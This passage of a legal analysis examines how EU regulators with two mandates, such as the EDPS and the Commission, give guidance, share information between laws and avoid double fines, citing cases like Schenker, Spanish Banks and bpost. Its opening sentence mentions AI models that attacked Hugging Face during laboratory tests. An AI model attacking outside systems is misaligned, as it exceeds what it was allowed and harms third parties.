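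In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported a dispute over whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess their models' risks properly, and that internal research doesn't excuse this failure. If that argument fails, the Commission can't use the Digital Services Act instead, because it regulates services that people use, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were in a laboratory.

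## In which capacity does the regulator speak when it gives guidance?

Most organisations seek a regulator's advice long before they face an investigation. They read its guidelines, go to its meetings and write to ask whether a plan is lawful. When the regulator enforces two laws, its answer may be correct under one but leave the organisation in breach of the other.

### Two EDPS documents with opposite notices

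The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) states in two places that the EDPS issued it as data protection authority "and not in his role as market surveillance authority under the AI Act". The EDPS's plan for 2026–2027, which it calls its Compass, came about four months later and carries the opposite notice.

Suppose an EU agency buys a commercial chatbot to draft letters and summarise documents. A year later its personnel department starts using the chatbot to rank job applications, a high-risk use under point 4 of Annex III.

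| The agency's question | Guidance of November 2025 | Compass of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong with personal data? | A detailed list of risks, with technical measures for each | No advice |
| What if the agency cannot reduce a risk? | Find another solution and consult the EDPS first | A network of contacts and a pilot sandbox |
| When does the chatbot become high-risk? | Outside the capacity in which the EDPS wrote it | No criteria |
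| What will an AI Act inspection look like? | Outside that capacity | The EDPS intends to write audit procedures |

The guidance is useful for the first purchase. It covers fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights over their data, and warns about vendors that give unclear information about their systems. But the agency has to judge for itself how likely and serious each risk is. The EDPS also warns that the document "shall not be relied upon as a set of compliance guidelines", so it gives the agency little protection even under data protection law.

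The Compass is a strategy paper, and an agency can rely on it for even less. It commits the EDPS to writing procedures for complaints, fines, audits and incident reports. It also explains how the EDPS will choose projects for the pilot sandbox, giving priority to widespread, risky or novel systems that other institutions can learn from.

Neither document includes a warning about what happens when the agency's personnel department starts using the chatbot to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the system's provider. The agency would then be responsible for the conformity assessment and technical documentation of a chatbot it did not build. The original vendor normally has to help, but under the July 2026 amendment it is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk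 one.

Someone who doesn't read the notices could easily miss the capacity in which the EDPS is speaking. On its website, the EDPS describes itself as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority", although it has a separate complaints page for the AI Act. Even its data protection guidance uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

### What the notices do in law

The notices don't change the EDPS's powers, which come from the two laws. They affect what a reader can later hold the EDPS to.

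EU law protects people who relied on an authority's assurances, under the principle of legitimate expectations. The EU courts apply three conditions:

- The person received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source.
- The assurances could reasonably create an expectation in the mind of the person who received them.
- The assurances complied with the law.

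General guidance rarely meets the first condition, especially if it carries a notice telling readers not to rely on it. A letter answering the agency's question about its own chatbot is more likely to meet it. The last condition is strict, because incorrect legal advice from an authority does not make unlawful conduct lawful. It is also unclear how far an EU agency, unlike the chatbot's vendor, could use the principle against another EU body, since the courts developed it mainly to protect individuals and companies.

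An authority can also bind itself through the guidance it publishes. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not simply depart from its published guidelines on fines, because doing so might breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. If the EDPS published rules for choosing which AI systems to audit, it would have to follow them or give good reasons for an exception. If it stated that it wrote the rules only as market surveillance authority, they would not limit its data protection audits.

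A notice is much weaker against a specific promise. If the regulator told the agency, in a letter headed as data protection advice, that its record-keeping also satisfied the AI Act, a court would probably give more weight to that statement than to the heading.

### The limit in *Schenker*

The leading case on advice given under the wrong law is *Schenker* (C-681/11), which the Court of Justice decided in June 2013. A group of Austrian freight companies had agreed prices for domestic transport. In 1996 an Austrian cartel court accepted the arrangement as a "minor cartel", which Austrian law allowed, and the companies' lawyers also told them it was lawful. After the European Commission inspected the industry in 2007, the Austrian competition authority asked for fines under EU competition law. A court in Vienna refused because it thought the companies were not at fault.

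The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a company cannot escape a fine because a lawyer or a national competition authority led it to believe that its conduct was lawful. It found that the companies had no legitimate expectation that their arrangement complied with EU competition law, because national authorities have no power to declare conduct lawful under it, and the Austrian authority had examined the arrangement only under national law.

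The first reason does not apply to the EDPS, which has authority under both laws, so the agency did ask the right body. The second reason does apply, and it is easy to prove from the notices, which show that the EDPS considered only one law when it wrote the document.

The Court has also relied on *Schenker* outside competition law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), it did so when explaining that an organisation can be at fault under the GDPR even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law.

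### Can the EDPS fine an agency for following its advice?

Suppose the agency asks the EDPS's data protection staff how long to keep the logs of what the chatbot did with each application. They advise deleting the logs after 30 days because they contain details about applicants. From December 2027 the AI Act will require the agency to keep the logs of such a system for at least six months. The EDPS then inspects the agency as market surveillance authority and finds that most of the logs no longer exist.

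Under the reasoning in *Schenker*, the EDPS can probably fine the agency, because the advice concerned another law. The agency has two good replies, though. First, Article 100 of the AI Act, which governs fines on EU institutions, requires the EDPS to consider how far the institution was responsible, and an agency that asked first and did what the EDPS told it to do was hardly careless. The second, stronger reply is that the six-month rule does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The agency can therefore cite the letter as evidence of what data protection law required, even if the letter gave no assurance under the AI Act. An order to keep the logs longer in future seems much more likely than a fine.

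Companies that deal with the Commission have weaker grounds for claiming they were given an assurance. If the officials who review OpenAI's first risk assessment of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act raise no objection, OpenAI still has no assurance under the AI Act, because the AI Office can investigate afterwards and silence is not a precise assurance.

### Consulting oneself under Article 70(8)

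The AI Act has a rule meant to prevent such contradictions. Under Article 70(8), as the July 2026 amendment restates it, national authorities may give guidance on the Act, particularly to smaller companies. Before advising on an AI system in an area that other EU law covers, they must consult the authorities under that law, "as appropriate". When an EU institution uses the system, references in the Act to national authorities mean the EDPS.

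If the EDPS advises our agency under the AI Act about ranking applicants, it must therefore consult itself, as the authority responsible for data protection in EU institutions. The Compass cites Article 70(8) as the basis for its guidance and mentions the duty to take account of the Commission and the AI Board, but not the duty to consult. Article 70(8) does not require consultation in the other direction, so the data protection staff who advised on the 30 days did not have to consult their AI colleagues.

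The Bundesnetzagentur can be in the same position when it advises an electricity network on AI, since it is also the energy regulator. But its advice on personal data would involve a separate data protection authority.

Consultation between separate bodies leaves a record. In April 2026 the Commission was deciding how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must share search data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms. It asked for comments from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions. The reply from the Board's chair, Talus (2026), came in less than three weeks and is public. The Board pointed out that the Commission's measures would anonymise only the person who typed a search, so the GDPR would still apply to anyone else's personal data in the material. It added that the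 same measures might not be enough in other cases.

Anyone can now check whether the Commission took these points into account. When the EDPS consults itself, a short conversation may be enough to satisfy Article 70(8), and the agency would never learn that its two sides disagreed. The new rules of procedure that Wiewiórowski is considering would give Article 70(8) some effect in such cases if they required the data protection side to write down its opinion and the EDPS to publish it with the guidance.

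### The sandbox rule on fines

A regulatory sandbox offers firmer protection than a legitimate expectation. Under Article 57(12) (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act on prospective providers who keep to the agreed plan and conditions and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant does not have to prove that it received a precise assurance or that the guidance was legally correct.

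The protection can extend to other laws. If the authorities responsible for another law were actively involved in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on complying with that law, they may not impose fines under it either. This could be the most valuable part for a company, since GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rule covers only fines, so authorities can still order changes or stop the tests, and the participant remains liable for damage to other people.

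Article 57(10) requires the AI authority to bring in the data protection authority whenever a sandbox project involves personal data. A draft of the Commission's detailed sandbox rules, which the Italian foundation Astrid hosts, adds that the data protection authority should supervise the processing of personal data for development, training or testing. The authority may still not count as "actively involved" if its staff attend meetings but give no advice. Staff may prefer to say little, because giving guidance means giving up the power to fine. A company should therefore ask for the data protection authority's guidance in writing before its tests begin.

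The wording of Article 57(12) causes a further difficulty in a sandbox that the EDPS runs. It refers to "other competent authorities", and the EDPS is not an "other" authority to itself. On a literal reading, the extension to data protection law could never apply there. It makes more sense to ask whether the EDPS was involved in each capacity. On that reading, a sandbox letter with an "AI Act only" notice would protect the agency from AI Act fines but leave it exposed under data protection law.

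This matters less to EU agencies than to companies, because the EDPS can impose much higher fines on an agency under the AI Act than under data protection law.

The rule protects prospective providers but does not mention deployers, so it would not protect the agency that wants a chatbot for letters. The agency that plans to rank applicants could qualify because it would become a provider. Neither should count on the EDPS's current pilot, which the EDPS is using to find out whether it can run a sandbox under Article 57 at all. Until it runs one, a participant can probably rely only on the general principle of legitimate expectations.

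### One text for two laws

The other approach is to explain both laws together. The EDPB did this alone in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026, a year after the first draft. The guidelines answer questions that neither law settles by itself. For instance, a platform may rely on its duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act as a legal basis for processing personal data if the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it should avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and that duty alone does not justify permanently storing a user's age.

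The advice is practical, but it comes from a body with one mandate. A platform that follows it has good arguments before a data protection authority but weaker ones before the Commission, which did not adopt the text.

The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations, which mostly wanted help applying the guidelines. Public authorities asked for legal certainty and no conflicting enforcement. These requests are in tension because detailed examples make guidance useful but also give others more to hold the regulator to later.

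Joint guidelines come closer to satisfying both. The Commission and the EDPB produced their first set, on the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR, in October 2025. They prepared it "each within their respective mandates", according to the IDPC's *DMA and GDPR* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Both bodies must adopt the final version, as the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* explains, so a company can cite it to either. The guidelines need no disclaimer excluding one of the laws.

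But joint guidelines are slow to produce. The two institutions started work on that first set in September 2024, as CADE's *EU seeks public input on how Digital Markets Act and data protection* reports, and it was still a draft in May 2026, though the Commission had already drawn on it for the Alphabet case.

The equivalent guidelines for the AI Act and the GDPR are later still. In November 2025 Wiewiórowski expected them early in 2026, according to *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS said "later this year". An EU official then said the text would not wait for the amendment of the AI Act, as reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In June a first draft "could come soon" and a final version was possible by the end of the year, according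 to Roccia's column for privacy professionals, *A view from Brussels*. No draft seems to have appeared by early December. Some of the delay may have been sensible, since the guidelines are meant to explain the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias, which the July amendment rewrote.

Roccia reports that the guidelines will also cover transparency, accountability and risk assessments, with concrete examples. An EDPB official said that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act will most likely need a data protection impact assessment too, though the reverse is not always true. The guidelines may let organisations such as hospitals and city councils put both assessments in one document, which would save them work. A regulator writing in only one capacity cannot give this kind of answer.

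Even so, the guidelines will not settle matters for our agency. Its AI Act supervisor is the EDPS, which has a seat on the EDPB but need only take the Commission's guidance into account "as appropriate". The EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act. The guidelines will also explain the GDPR, which is similar to Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 but not interchangeable with it. For example, the amended Article 27(4) of the AI Act lets an organisation reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, but it refers only to assessments under the GDPR and the police directive, not to those under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725.

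The EDPS could fill these gaps faster than the Commission and the EDPB can, because it doesn't have to negotiate with another institution. It could publish one guide to buying generative AI, with a data protection part and an AI Act part, and state in each what it will accept as supervisor under that law. Readers could then tell from the notices which mandate each piece of advice falls under. The present notices are legally careful, and the EDPS had reason to use them while it was building its AI unit and Parliament was amending the Act. But they leave the agency to combine the two laws by itself, and if it gets this wrong, it will have to answer to the EDPS.

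## Can the regulator use under one law what it learned under another?

An agency that asks the EDPS for advice about a chatbot reveals what the chatbot does, and the EDPS might later want to use that against the agency under another law it enforces. Regulators learn far more from inspections and compulsory questions. Under EU law, a regulator can usually start investigating under one law because of something it learned under another. To use the same document as evidence, it generally needs a legal provision that expressly allows it to do so. An information wall is a rule or arrangement that stops information gathered under one mandate from being used under another.

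### The new EU rules

The European Union added several rules on this to the AI Act in July 2026, and they don't fit together well. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act. This limit covers what the Office learns from its requests for information, its on-site inspections, its orders for access to an AI system and the outside experts it appoints. It doesn't cover documents about general-purpose models or what companies reveal in a sandbox, which reach the Office under other articles.

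This restriction applies only when information gathered under one law would be used under another. The AI Office can use what it learns about a company's chatbot when it examines the company's underlying model, because both examinations are carried out under the AI Act.

Article 79(5) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, sets a similar rule. The Commission may use what it collects through requests for information, interviews and inspections only for the purpose of that Act. The rule doesn't mention what the Commission learns under Article 72, which lets it order a platform to explain its algorithms and open its databases. Nor does it mention the yearly risk assessments and audit reports that platforms must submit. Article 84 forbids officials to disclose confidential information from any of these sources, but it doesn't expressly forbid them to use it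 for another purpose.

Under Recital 32 of the July amendment, authorities may use information obtained under either law to supervise or enforce the other "only provided the undertaking [the company] agrees". But the same recital lets the platform officials ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on any risk assessment of the system under the AI Act. The AI Office could hardly give a useful opinion on a chatbot without using what it knows about the chatbot.

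Article 77(1b) requires market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights to help each other, including by exchanging information that either side needs to enforce the AI Act or its own law. They do not need the company's agreement. Under Article 77(1a), the market surveillance authority may have to request documents from a provider or deployer so that it can pass them on.

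Suppose Ireland's data protection authority is investigating whether a chatbot's provider used personal data lawfully, and asks the AI Office for its test records. Article 77 requires the Office to help, but Article 75a(8) limits the use of the records to AI Act purposes. Handing them over probably serves such a purpose, because Article 77 is itself part of the AI Act, and the legislators plainly expected the recipient to use the records.

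Oddly, the AI Office must then give an authority in Dublin information that its colleagues on the Commission's platform team may use only if the company agrees. The platform team can't rely on Article 77, which gives the right of access to "national" bodies. The difference is defensible, since the platform team has strong powers to question the platform itself, while an equality body may have no power over an AI provider.

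### How much force does a recital have?

The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that an act's preamble cannot justify departing from its articles. Courts still read the articles in light of the recitals in the preamble, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

This creates a small problem for the consent rule. Articles 75a(8) and 79(5) contain no exception for companies that consent. A company that consented and was later fined could argue that its consent had no legal effect. It would probably lose, because the two articles exist largely to protect companies, and a company can usually give up its own protection.

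The opposite problem arises with the yearly risk reports, since no article expressly limits their use to the Digital Services Act. If the AI Office used a confidential report without the company's agreement, a recital alone would not be enough to have the decision annulled, but the company could also rely on a case from 1992.

### Spanish Banks

From March 1987 the Commission sent Spanish banks requests for information under EU competition law. A year later the banks and their association also notified the Commission of their arrangements on a standard form, hoping it would clear or exempt the arrangements. The Commission had to send copies of such documents to the national authorities. When Spain's competition authority brought a case under a 1963 Spanish law, the banks objected that it was relying on what they had told the Commission.

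In the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 1992* (1992), usually called *Spanish Banks* (C-67/91), the judges ruled that national authorities could not use the unpublished information as evidence. They gave two main reasons:

- A company has a right to know, when it answers a question, what the question is for and on what legal basis the authority asks it. That right would mean little if another authority could use the answer in a different procedure.
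- Professional secrecy covers use as well as disclosure. Officials who lawfully hold confidential information may not use it for a different purpose unless an express provision allows them to.

However, the judges did not expect the Spanish authority to suffer "acute amnesia". It could consider the information when deciding whether to open a case, and then prove the facts with evidence it had gathered under Spanish law.

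The old competition regulation expressly protected answers to the Commission's questions but didn't mention the forms that the banks had sent in voluntarily. The Court protected the forms too. A company that notified an agreement risked having it banned, but in return it could not be fined for continuing the agreement after notification. This immunity would be worth less if national authorities could impose fines based on the form. By the same reasoning, a platform's confidential risk report is protected even though Article 79(5) doesn't list it, but the comparison is imperfect because platforms must submit these reports.

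The protective rule in *Spanish Banks* limited the use of information to "the purpose of the relevant request or investigation", which is close to the wording of Article 75a(8). A court would therefore probably read the new article the same way and let the regulator use the information as a lead. Recital 32 may be stricter, because it covers "supervision" as well as enforcement, and looking into a suspicion is arguably supervision.

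*Spanish Banks* concerned two separate authorities, but the Court has applied the same distinction to a single authority. In *Dow Benelux* (85/87, 1989), it held that the Commission could open a new inquiry into something it had come across by chance in an earlier investigation. In *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (C-238/99 P, 2002), the Commission had asked companies for fresh copies of documents that it already held from a cartel investigation into another plastic. The Court allowed the Commission to use the copies as evidence.

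If a regulator holds both mandates, the limit on reusing information mostly requires it to request the information again, and it already knows which document to ask for. The company still benefits, because it learns of the new suspicion, has time to prepare and can challenge the second request in court.

### A chatbot inside a designated platform

Suppose a company runs a social network that the Commission has designated as very large, and adds a chatbot built on its own model. The company's internal tests show that the chatbot sometimes encourages teenagers to hurt themselves when they say they want to. The Commission's platform team is looking at how the network protects minors, while the AI Office is examining the chatbot.

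| Document | Who has it, and how | Can the other team use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published version of the yearly risk report | Everyone | Yes |
| Confidential version of the report, and the audit | Platform team, because the company must submit them | As evidence, only if the company agrees |
| Answers to questions about teenage users | Platform team, by request under Article 67 | As evidence, only if the company agrees |
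| Explanation of the algorithm that promotes the chatbot | Platform team, by order under Article 72 | As evidence, only if the company agrees |
| Internal tests on self-harm | AI Office, by request under Article 75a | As evidence, only if the company agrees |
| Technical documentation of the model | AI Office, under the rules on general-purpose models | As evidence, only if the company agrees |
| A parent's complaint with screenshots | AI Office, as a complaint under the AI Act | Yes, on a sensible reading |

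The answer for the technical documentation is the least certain, because Article 75a(8) does not cover it and the consent rule rests on recital 32 and *Spanish Banks*. The answer in the last row depends on not reading recital 32 literally. Read literally, the recital covers all information obtained under either law, so the Commission would need the company's permission to use a parent's complaint against that company. The legislators are unlikely to have intended that, and the parent could send the screenshots to both teams anyway.

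The company's internal tests matter most. The platform team asks the AI Office for its opinion, and the Office replies that the safeguards for minors look weak and that the company has tested them. The platform team then sends the company its own request under the Digital Services Act for all tests of how the chatbot answers users under 18. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose. If the team makes the request by a formal decision, the company must answer, and it can be fined up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover for an incorrect or incomplete answer. Once the tests arrive, the platform team can use them like any other evidence.

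The Commission cannot skip this step and base a fine on the opinion alone. Under Article 79, it may base its decisions only on objections that the company has been able to comment on, and the company's right to see the file does not extend to internal documents. An opinion that the company never sees is therefore a poor basis for a decision, but it is useful for deciding what to ask for.

The second request may take weeks. The Digital Services Act allows interim measures against urgent and serious harm, but the Commission first has to show an apparent breach. Recital 32 makes no exception for emergencies, and neither do Articles 75a(8) and 79(5). If the company refused to agree, the Commission would hold proof of the danger while its platform team waited for a second copy. The AI Office could act in the meantime only if the chatbot also broke the AI Act, which places few duties on a general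 chatbot that isn't high-risk.

The Commission also sends copies of its Digital Services Act requests for information to the national coordinators for that law. The AI Office sends copies of its own requests to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is located. If that country is Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur may receive both sets and could work out from the questions what the Commission suspects.

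Outsiders can check very little of how a regulator uses information across laws. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the Commission's dealings with X, found the enforcement process largely opaque because few of the legal documents are public. A company will notice if its answers reappear in the wrong case, but users cannot tell whether limits on sharing information between cases have delayed help for them.

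### When the EDPS requests files from itself

Article 75a(8) binds only the AI Office, so no express rule limits the EDPS to using AI Act information for AI Act purposes. The EDPS must still follow Article 78 of the Act, which requires authorities to keep information confidential, request only what is strictly necessary, and delete data they no longer need for the original purpose.

The EDPS lists itself, as data protection authority, among the bodies that may request AI Act files. Article 77 refers to "national" bodies, and the EDPS is not one. Its reading is reasonable, though, because the Act generally puts the EDPS in the place of national authorities when EU institutions use AI. Since July 2026, the article has no longer limited these requests to high-risk systems.

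The right is useful when the vendor holds the information. Data protection law already lets the EDPS demand whatever it needs from Frontex, but a company that only sells software to Frontex, and does not process travellers' data for it, is largely beyond the EDPS's reach as data protection authority. The vendor must still provide its technical documentation to the market surveillance authority.

Suppose the high-risk duties already apply, and several Black travellers complain under data protection law that the cameras keep confusing them with people on the watch-list. The data protection staff ask the AI Act unit how often the software fails for dark-skinned faces. The unit can obtain the vendor's test results and pass them on if the data protection staff need them for their task. Article 77 expressly allows this, so the evidence rule in *Spanish Banks* should not prevent it. The EDPS can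 then use the vendor's figures to show that Frontex relies on inaccurate data.

Information can also flow the other way. The AI Act unit might want the travellers' complaints, or the privacy risk assessment that Frontex wrote before it bought the cameras. The duty to exchange information in Article 77(1b) is mutual, so the unit can ask for these when it needs them to enforce the AI Act.

Camera logs show travellers' faces, so moving them from one unit to the other is itself a use of personal data, which the EDPS has to justify under the data protection law it enforces. Article 78 also seems to require the AI Act unit to delete the vendor's files as soon as its own inquiry ends, so the data protection staff may ask for them too late.

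The files of the examiners who certify biometric systems are more sensitive. A vendor might tell the examiners about a weakness so they can help judge whether its fix works. Article 31 binds the staff of notified bodies to professional secrecy, except where the law requires disclosure. Investigators can demand the technical documentation directly from the vendor, so they lose little if the examiners don't share their notes. But the vendor might stop volunteering weaknesses if it expected investigators to read those notes.

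Wiewiórowski told Parliament's working group that any new rules on cooperation between his two roles would have to respect strict necessity and the confidentiality of information, but he gave no details. Without detailed rules, one unit could request information from the other informally, leaving Frontex, the vendor and a court with no record of what the units shared or why.

### The European Central Bank's rules

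The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote down rules on sharing information between its functions in 2014, when it began to supervise the largest banks in the euro area. Article 25 of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) requires the ECB to keep supervision separate from monetary policy. Supervisory staff have their own reporting lines, and the ECB must publish internal rules on professional secrecy and on the exchange of information between the two functions.

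The European Central Bank (2014) did this in Decision ECB/2014/39. The side that owns a piece of confidential information normally decides who may see it, and the other side has to show that it needs to know. How hard the information is to obtain depends on what it reveals:

- Aggregated figures that identify no bank and give away no pending decision can pass on request.
- Raw data on named banks need the approval of the ECB's Executive Board.
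- Assessments and policy recommendations need the Board's express authorisation.
- In an emergency, each side must pass on whatever the other needs for it, without delay.

Under the ECB's rules, the side that receives confidential information has to analyse it independently, in light of its own objective. These rules are much more detailed than anything in the AI Act, and the chatbot case has no equivalent of their emergency rule.

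The Executive Board also settles disputes about access, but it is not neutral between the two functions, because all its members sit on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. Article 25 also created a formal procedure for a different kind of dispute between the two mandates. The Supervisory Board drafts decisions about banks, and the Governing Council can object to them. If national supervisors disagree about an objection, a Mediation Panel with one member from each participating country tries to resolve the matter by majority vote.

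The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) examined how well the ECB separated banking supervision from monetary policy. The auditors were concerned that some departments served both without clear rules and reporting lines to limit conflicts between the two. They also noted that the Governing Council controlled the supervisors' budget. They recommended that the ECB study the risks and monitor compliance with the separation.

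The auditors' criticism was about the risk of a leak, and they did not prove that one had happened. According to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*, they completed their assessment only "partially" because the ECB withheld many documents they considered necessary. The ECB replied that they did not need them. So nobody outside the ECB has shown whether Europe's most carefully written information wall works.

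The ECB's rules also differ in purpose from those in *Spanish Banks*. They mainly protect decisions from the wrong influence, with banks' rights of defence secondary. For example, they make it harder for officials to keep interest rates low because they know a particular bank is in trouble. The wall has a drawback here too, since examiners' ratings of banks can improve economic forecasts, as Peek, Rosengren and Tootell found. At the ECB, such ratings would count as assessments, so the economists who forecast inflation would need the Executive Board's authorisation to see them.

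### The US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and consumer protection law, including much of American privacy law, and has no comparable barrier between the two. Its secrecy rules mostly limit disclosure outside the agency. The FTC may not publish a company's trade secrets, and other agencies must promise confidentiality before seeing its files. Staff on a competition case can read what a company told the consumer protection staff and use it in court, where the company may ask the judge to keep it out of public view.

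AI companies have dealt with several parts of the FTC. In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through false statements by ChatGPT or poor data security. In January 2024 the agency ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to describe their investments and partnerships for a study of competition. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, about companion chatbots and their effects on children. In Europe, a regulator that received answers for one of these purposes could at most have used them as a reason to ask new questions for another.

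The FTC also frames its investigations broadly. In November 2023 its commissioners authorised staff to issue compulsory demands about AI products and services for the next ten years. A company that receives one may learn less about what the agency suspects than it would from a European Commission request, which must state a specific purpose.

Nobody can compare how candid companies are with the FTC and with the European Commission, because no outsider sees both sets of answers. Companies presumably have lawyers check every sentence they send to either regulator. When an answer is compulsory and a false one is punishable, barring the regulator from using it under another law probably does little for candour. The main benefit of such a bar is that the company knows what it may be accused of.

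### What companies reveal in sandboxes and test schemes

Candour matters more when companies come forward by choice, as they do in a sandbox. If the AI Office runs the sandbox, it has to cooperate closely with the authorities responsible for any other laws the sandbox covers. The platform team could therefore be present when a company explains the faults in its chatbot.

The sandbox protection against fines applies to the system being tested. If the company mentions that an older product already on sale has the same fault, Article 75a(8) doesn't cover the remark, because the AI Office did not learn of it under Article 75a. Under recital 32, the platform team could not use the remark as evidence unless the company agreed. The Court's reasoning about the banks' voluntary forms would lead to the same result, since companies enter a sandbox partly for the promise about fines. But the platform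 team could still treat the remark as a lead, and the company's lawyers will warn it of this.

Britain gives companies less protection on paper. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs two schemes for testing AI. In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms use computing power from Nvidia for early experiments, so they have few real customers to discuss. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system on real customers, and the FCA's staff help them judge whether it is safe.

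Neither scheme has a statutory barrier between the people who run the tests and the people who supervise the firm. Under the FCA's Principle 11, a regulated firm must tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If a bank discovers during live testing that its credit model turns down good applicants from an ethnic minority, it may have to report this whether or not it takes part in the scheme. Firms must also report their own significant breaches of competition law. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it an offence for FCA staff to pass confidential information to outsiders without consent or a legal exception, but it doesn't stop the FCA from using that information for its other functions.

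This has not kept large banks away. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first live testing group, which the FCA announced in December 2025. That is modest evidence that firms will talk without a wall, but these firms already tell the FCA a great deal, and they choose which systems to bring, so a bank would probably hold back a seriously biased model. Also in December, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, assured firms that the regulator would concentrate on egregious failures and not pursue every AI mistake. This promise may reassure banks as much as a wall would, but a new chief executive could drop it.

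### When is a wall worth its cost?

Suppose 100 companies each know of a fault that matters under two laws, and that fixing it is worth one unit of public benefit under each law. With the wall in place, the regulator can use what the companies say in a sandbox only under the first law.

| | Companies that come forward | Benefit under the first law | Benefit under the second law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
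| Wall, no leads allowed | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wall, with half the faults reached through leads | 60 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| No wall | 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

With these invented numbers, a complete wall is the worst choice. It would be better than no wall only if fewer than 30 companies came forward without it. A wall that allows leads does as well as no wall, as long as companies don't become more cautious once they know about the leads. If the second law adds little, say a tenth of a unit per fault, even the complete wall does better than no wall, by 60 to 49.5.

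For compulsory questions, the first column would hardly change, because the company has to answer either way. The wall then causes a delay and a second round of questions. CADE's *The Commission published a report assessing the Digital Services Act’s interaction* describes a Commission review that found platforms may sometimes have to supply similar information several times under different laws. The review did not cover evidence in investigations, but the consent rule adds to the same burden. A company that dislikes duplicate requests can let the two teams share its answers, though it might consent only for the documents that make it look good.

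The written EU rules protect compelled answers more strongly than voluntary disclosures, although candour depends more on protection when companies can choose what to disclose. Article 75a(8) protects answers that the AI Office can compel, but the only express protection for what companies volunteer in a sandbox is the general duty of confidentiality. Compelled answers deserve protection because a company should know the accusation before it has to speak, but a second request with a stated purpose already achieves that without requiring the company's permission.

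EU legislators have written more precise exceptions in other laws. Since 2004 the competition authorities have been allowed to exchange evidence and use it within set limits, which reversed part of *Spanish Banks*. Under Article 36 of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission may also use large platforms' reports of planned acquisitions for merger control, and their audited descriptions of how they profile consumers may be used to enforce the GDPR. A similar exception between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act could cover serious and urgent danger to people, as the ECB's emergency rule does for banks. The platform team could then immediately use the AI Office's proof that a chatbot encourages self-harm, and the company would still have the right to reply before any fine.

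## Can it penalise the same conduct twice?

A regulator that respects all the limits on sharing evidence can still end up with two complete cases about the same conduct, and EU law does not always stop it from fining the company in both. Ne bis in idem, the rule that nobody is tried or punished twice for the same conduct, appears in Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and protects companies as well as people. But the Court of Justice allows exceptions, which it defined in two judgments of 22 March 2022.

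Article 50 covers only criminal proceedings, but the Court can treat proceedings as criminal even if the law doesn't call them that, based on the nature of the offence and how severe the penalty could be. A fine of several per cent of a company's worldwide turnover almost certainly counts as criminal. An order to repair or withdraw an AI system normally doesn't, because its purpose is to remove a danger. A regulator can therefore usually combine a fine under one law with an order under another.

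### *bpost* and *Nordzucker*

In 2010 the Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts for bulk mail so that they depended on how much each sender posted. Firms that collected mail from many senders could no longer add the volumes together. In July 2011 the postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discriminating against these firms. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it €37.4 million for abusing a dominant position with the same discounts, after taking the postal fine into account. A Brussels court annulled the postal fine in March 2016 because it found no discrimination. Eight months later it annulled the competition fine too, on the ground that bpost had already faced proceedings over the same facts. Belgium's supreme court set aside the second ruling, and the case went to the EU Court of Justice.

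In competition cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union used to treat two proceedings as concerning the same offence only if both laws protected the same legal interest. In *bpost* (2022), the Court's adviser, Advocate General Bobek, wanted to apply that test throughout EU law. This would have made the rule against double punishment easy to avoid, since legislators rarely pass two laws for exactly the same purpose. The Court instead abandoned the test and looked only at the facts. Conduct is the same if the offender is the same and the events are "inextricably linked together in time and space", so similar facts are not enough.

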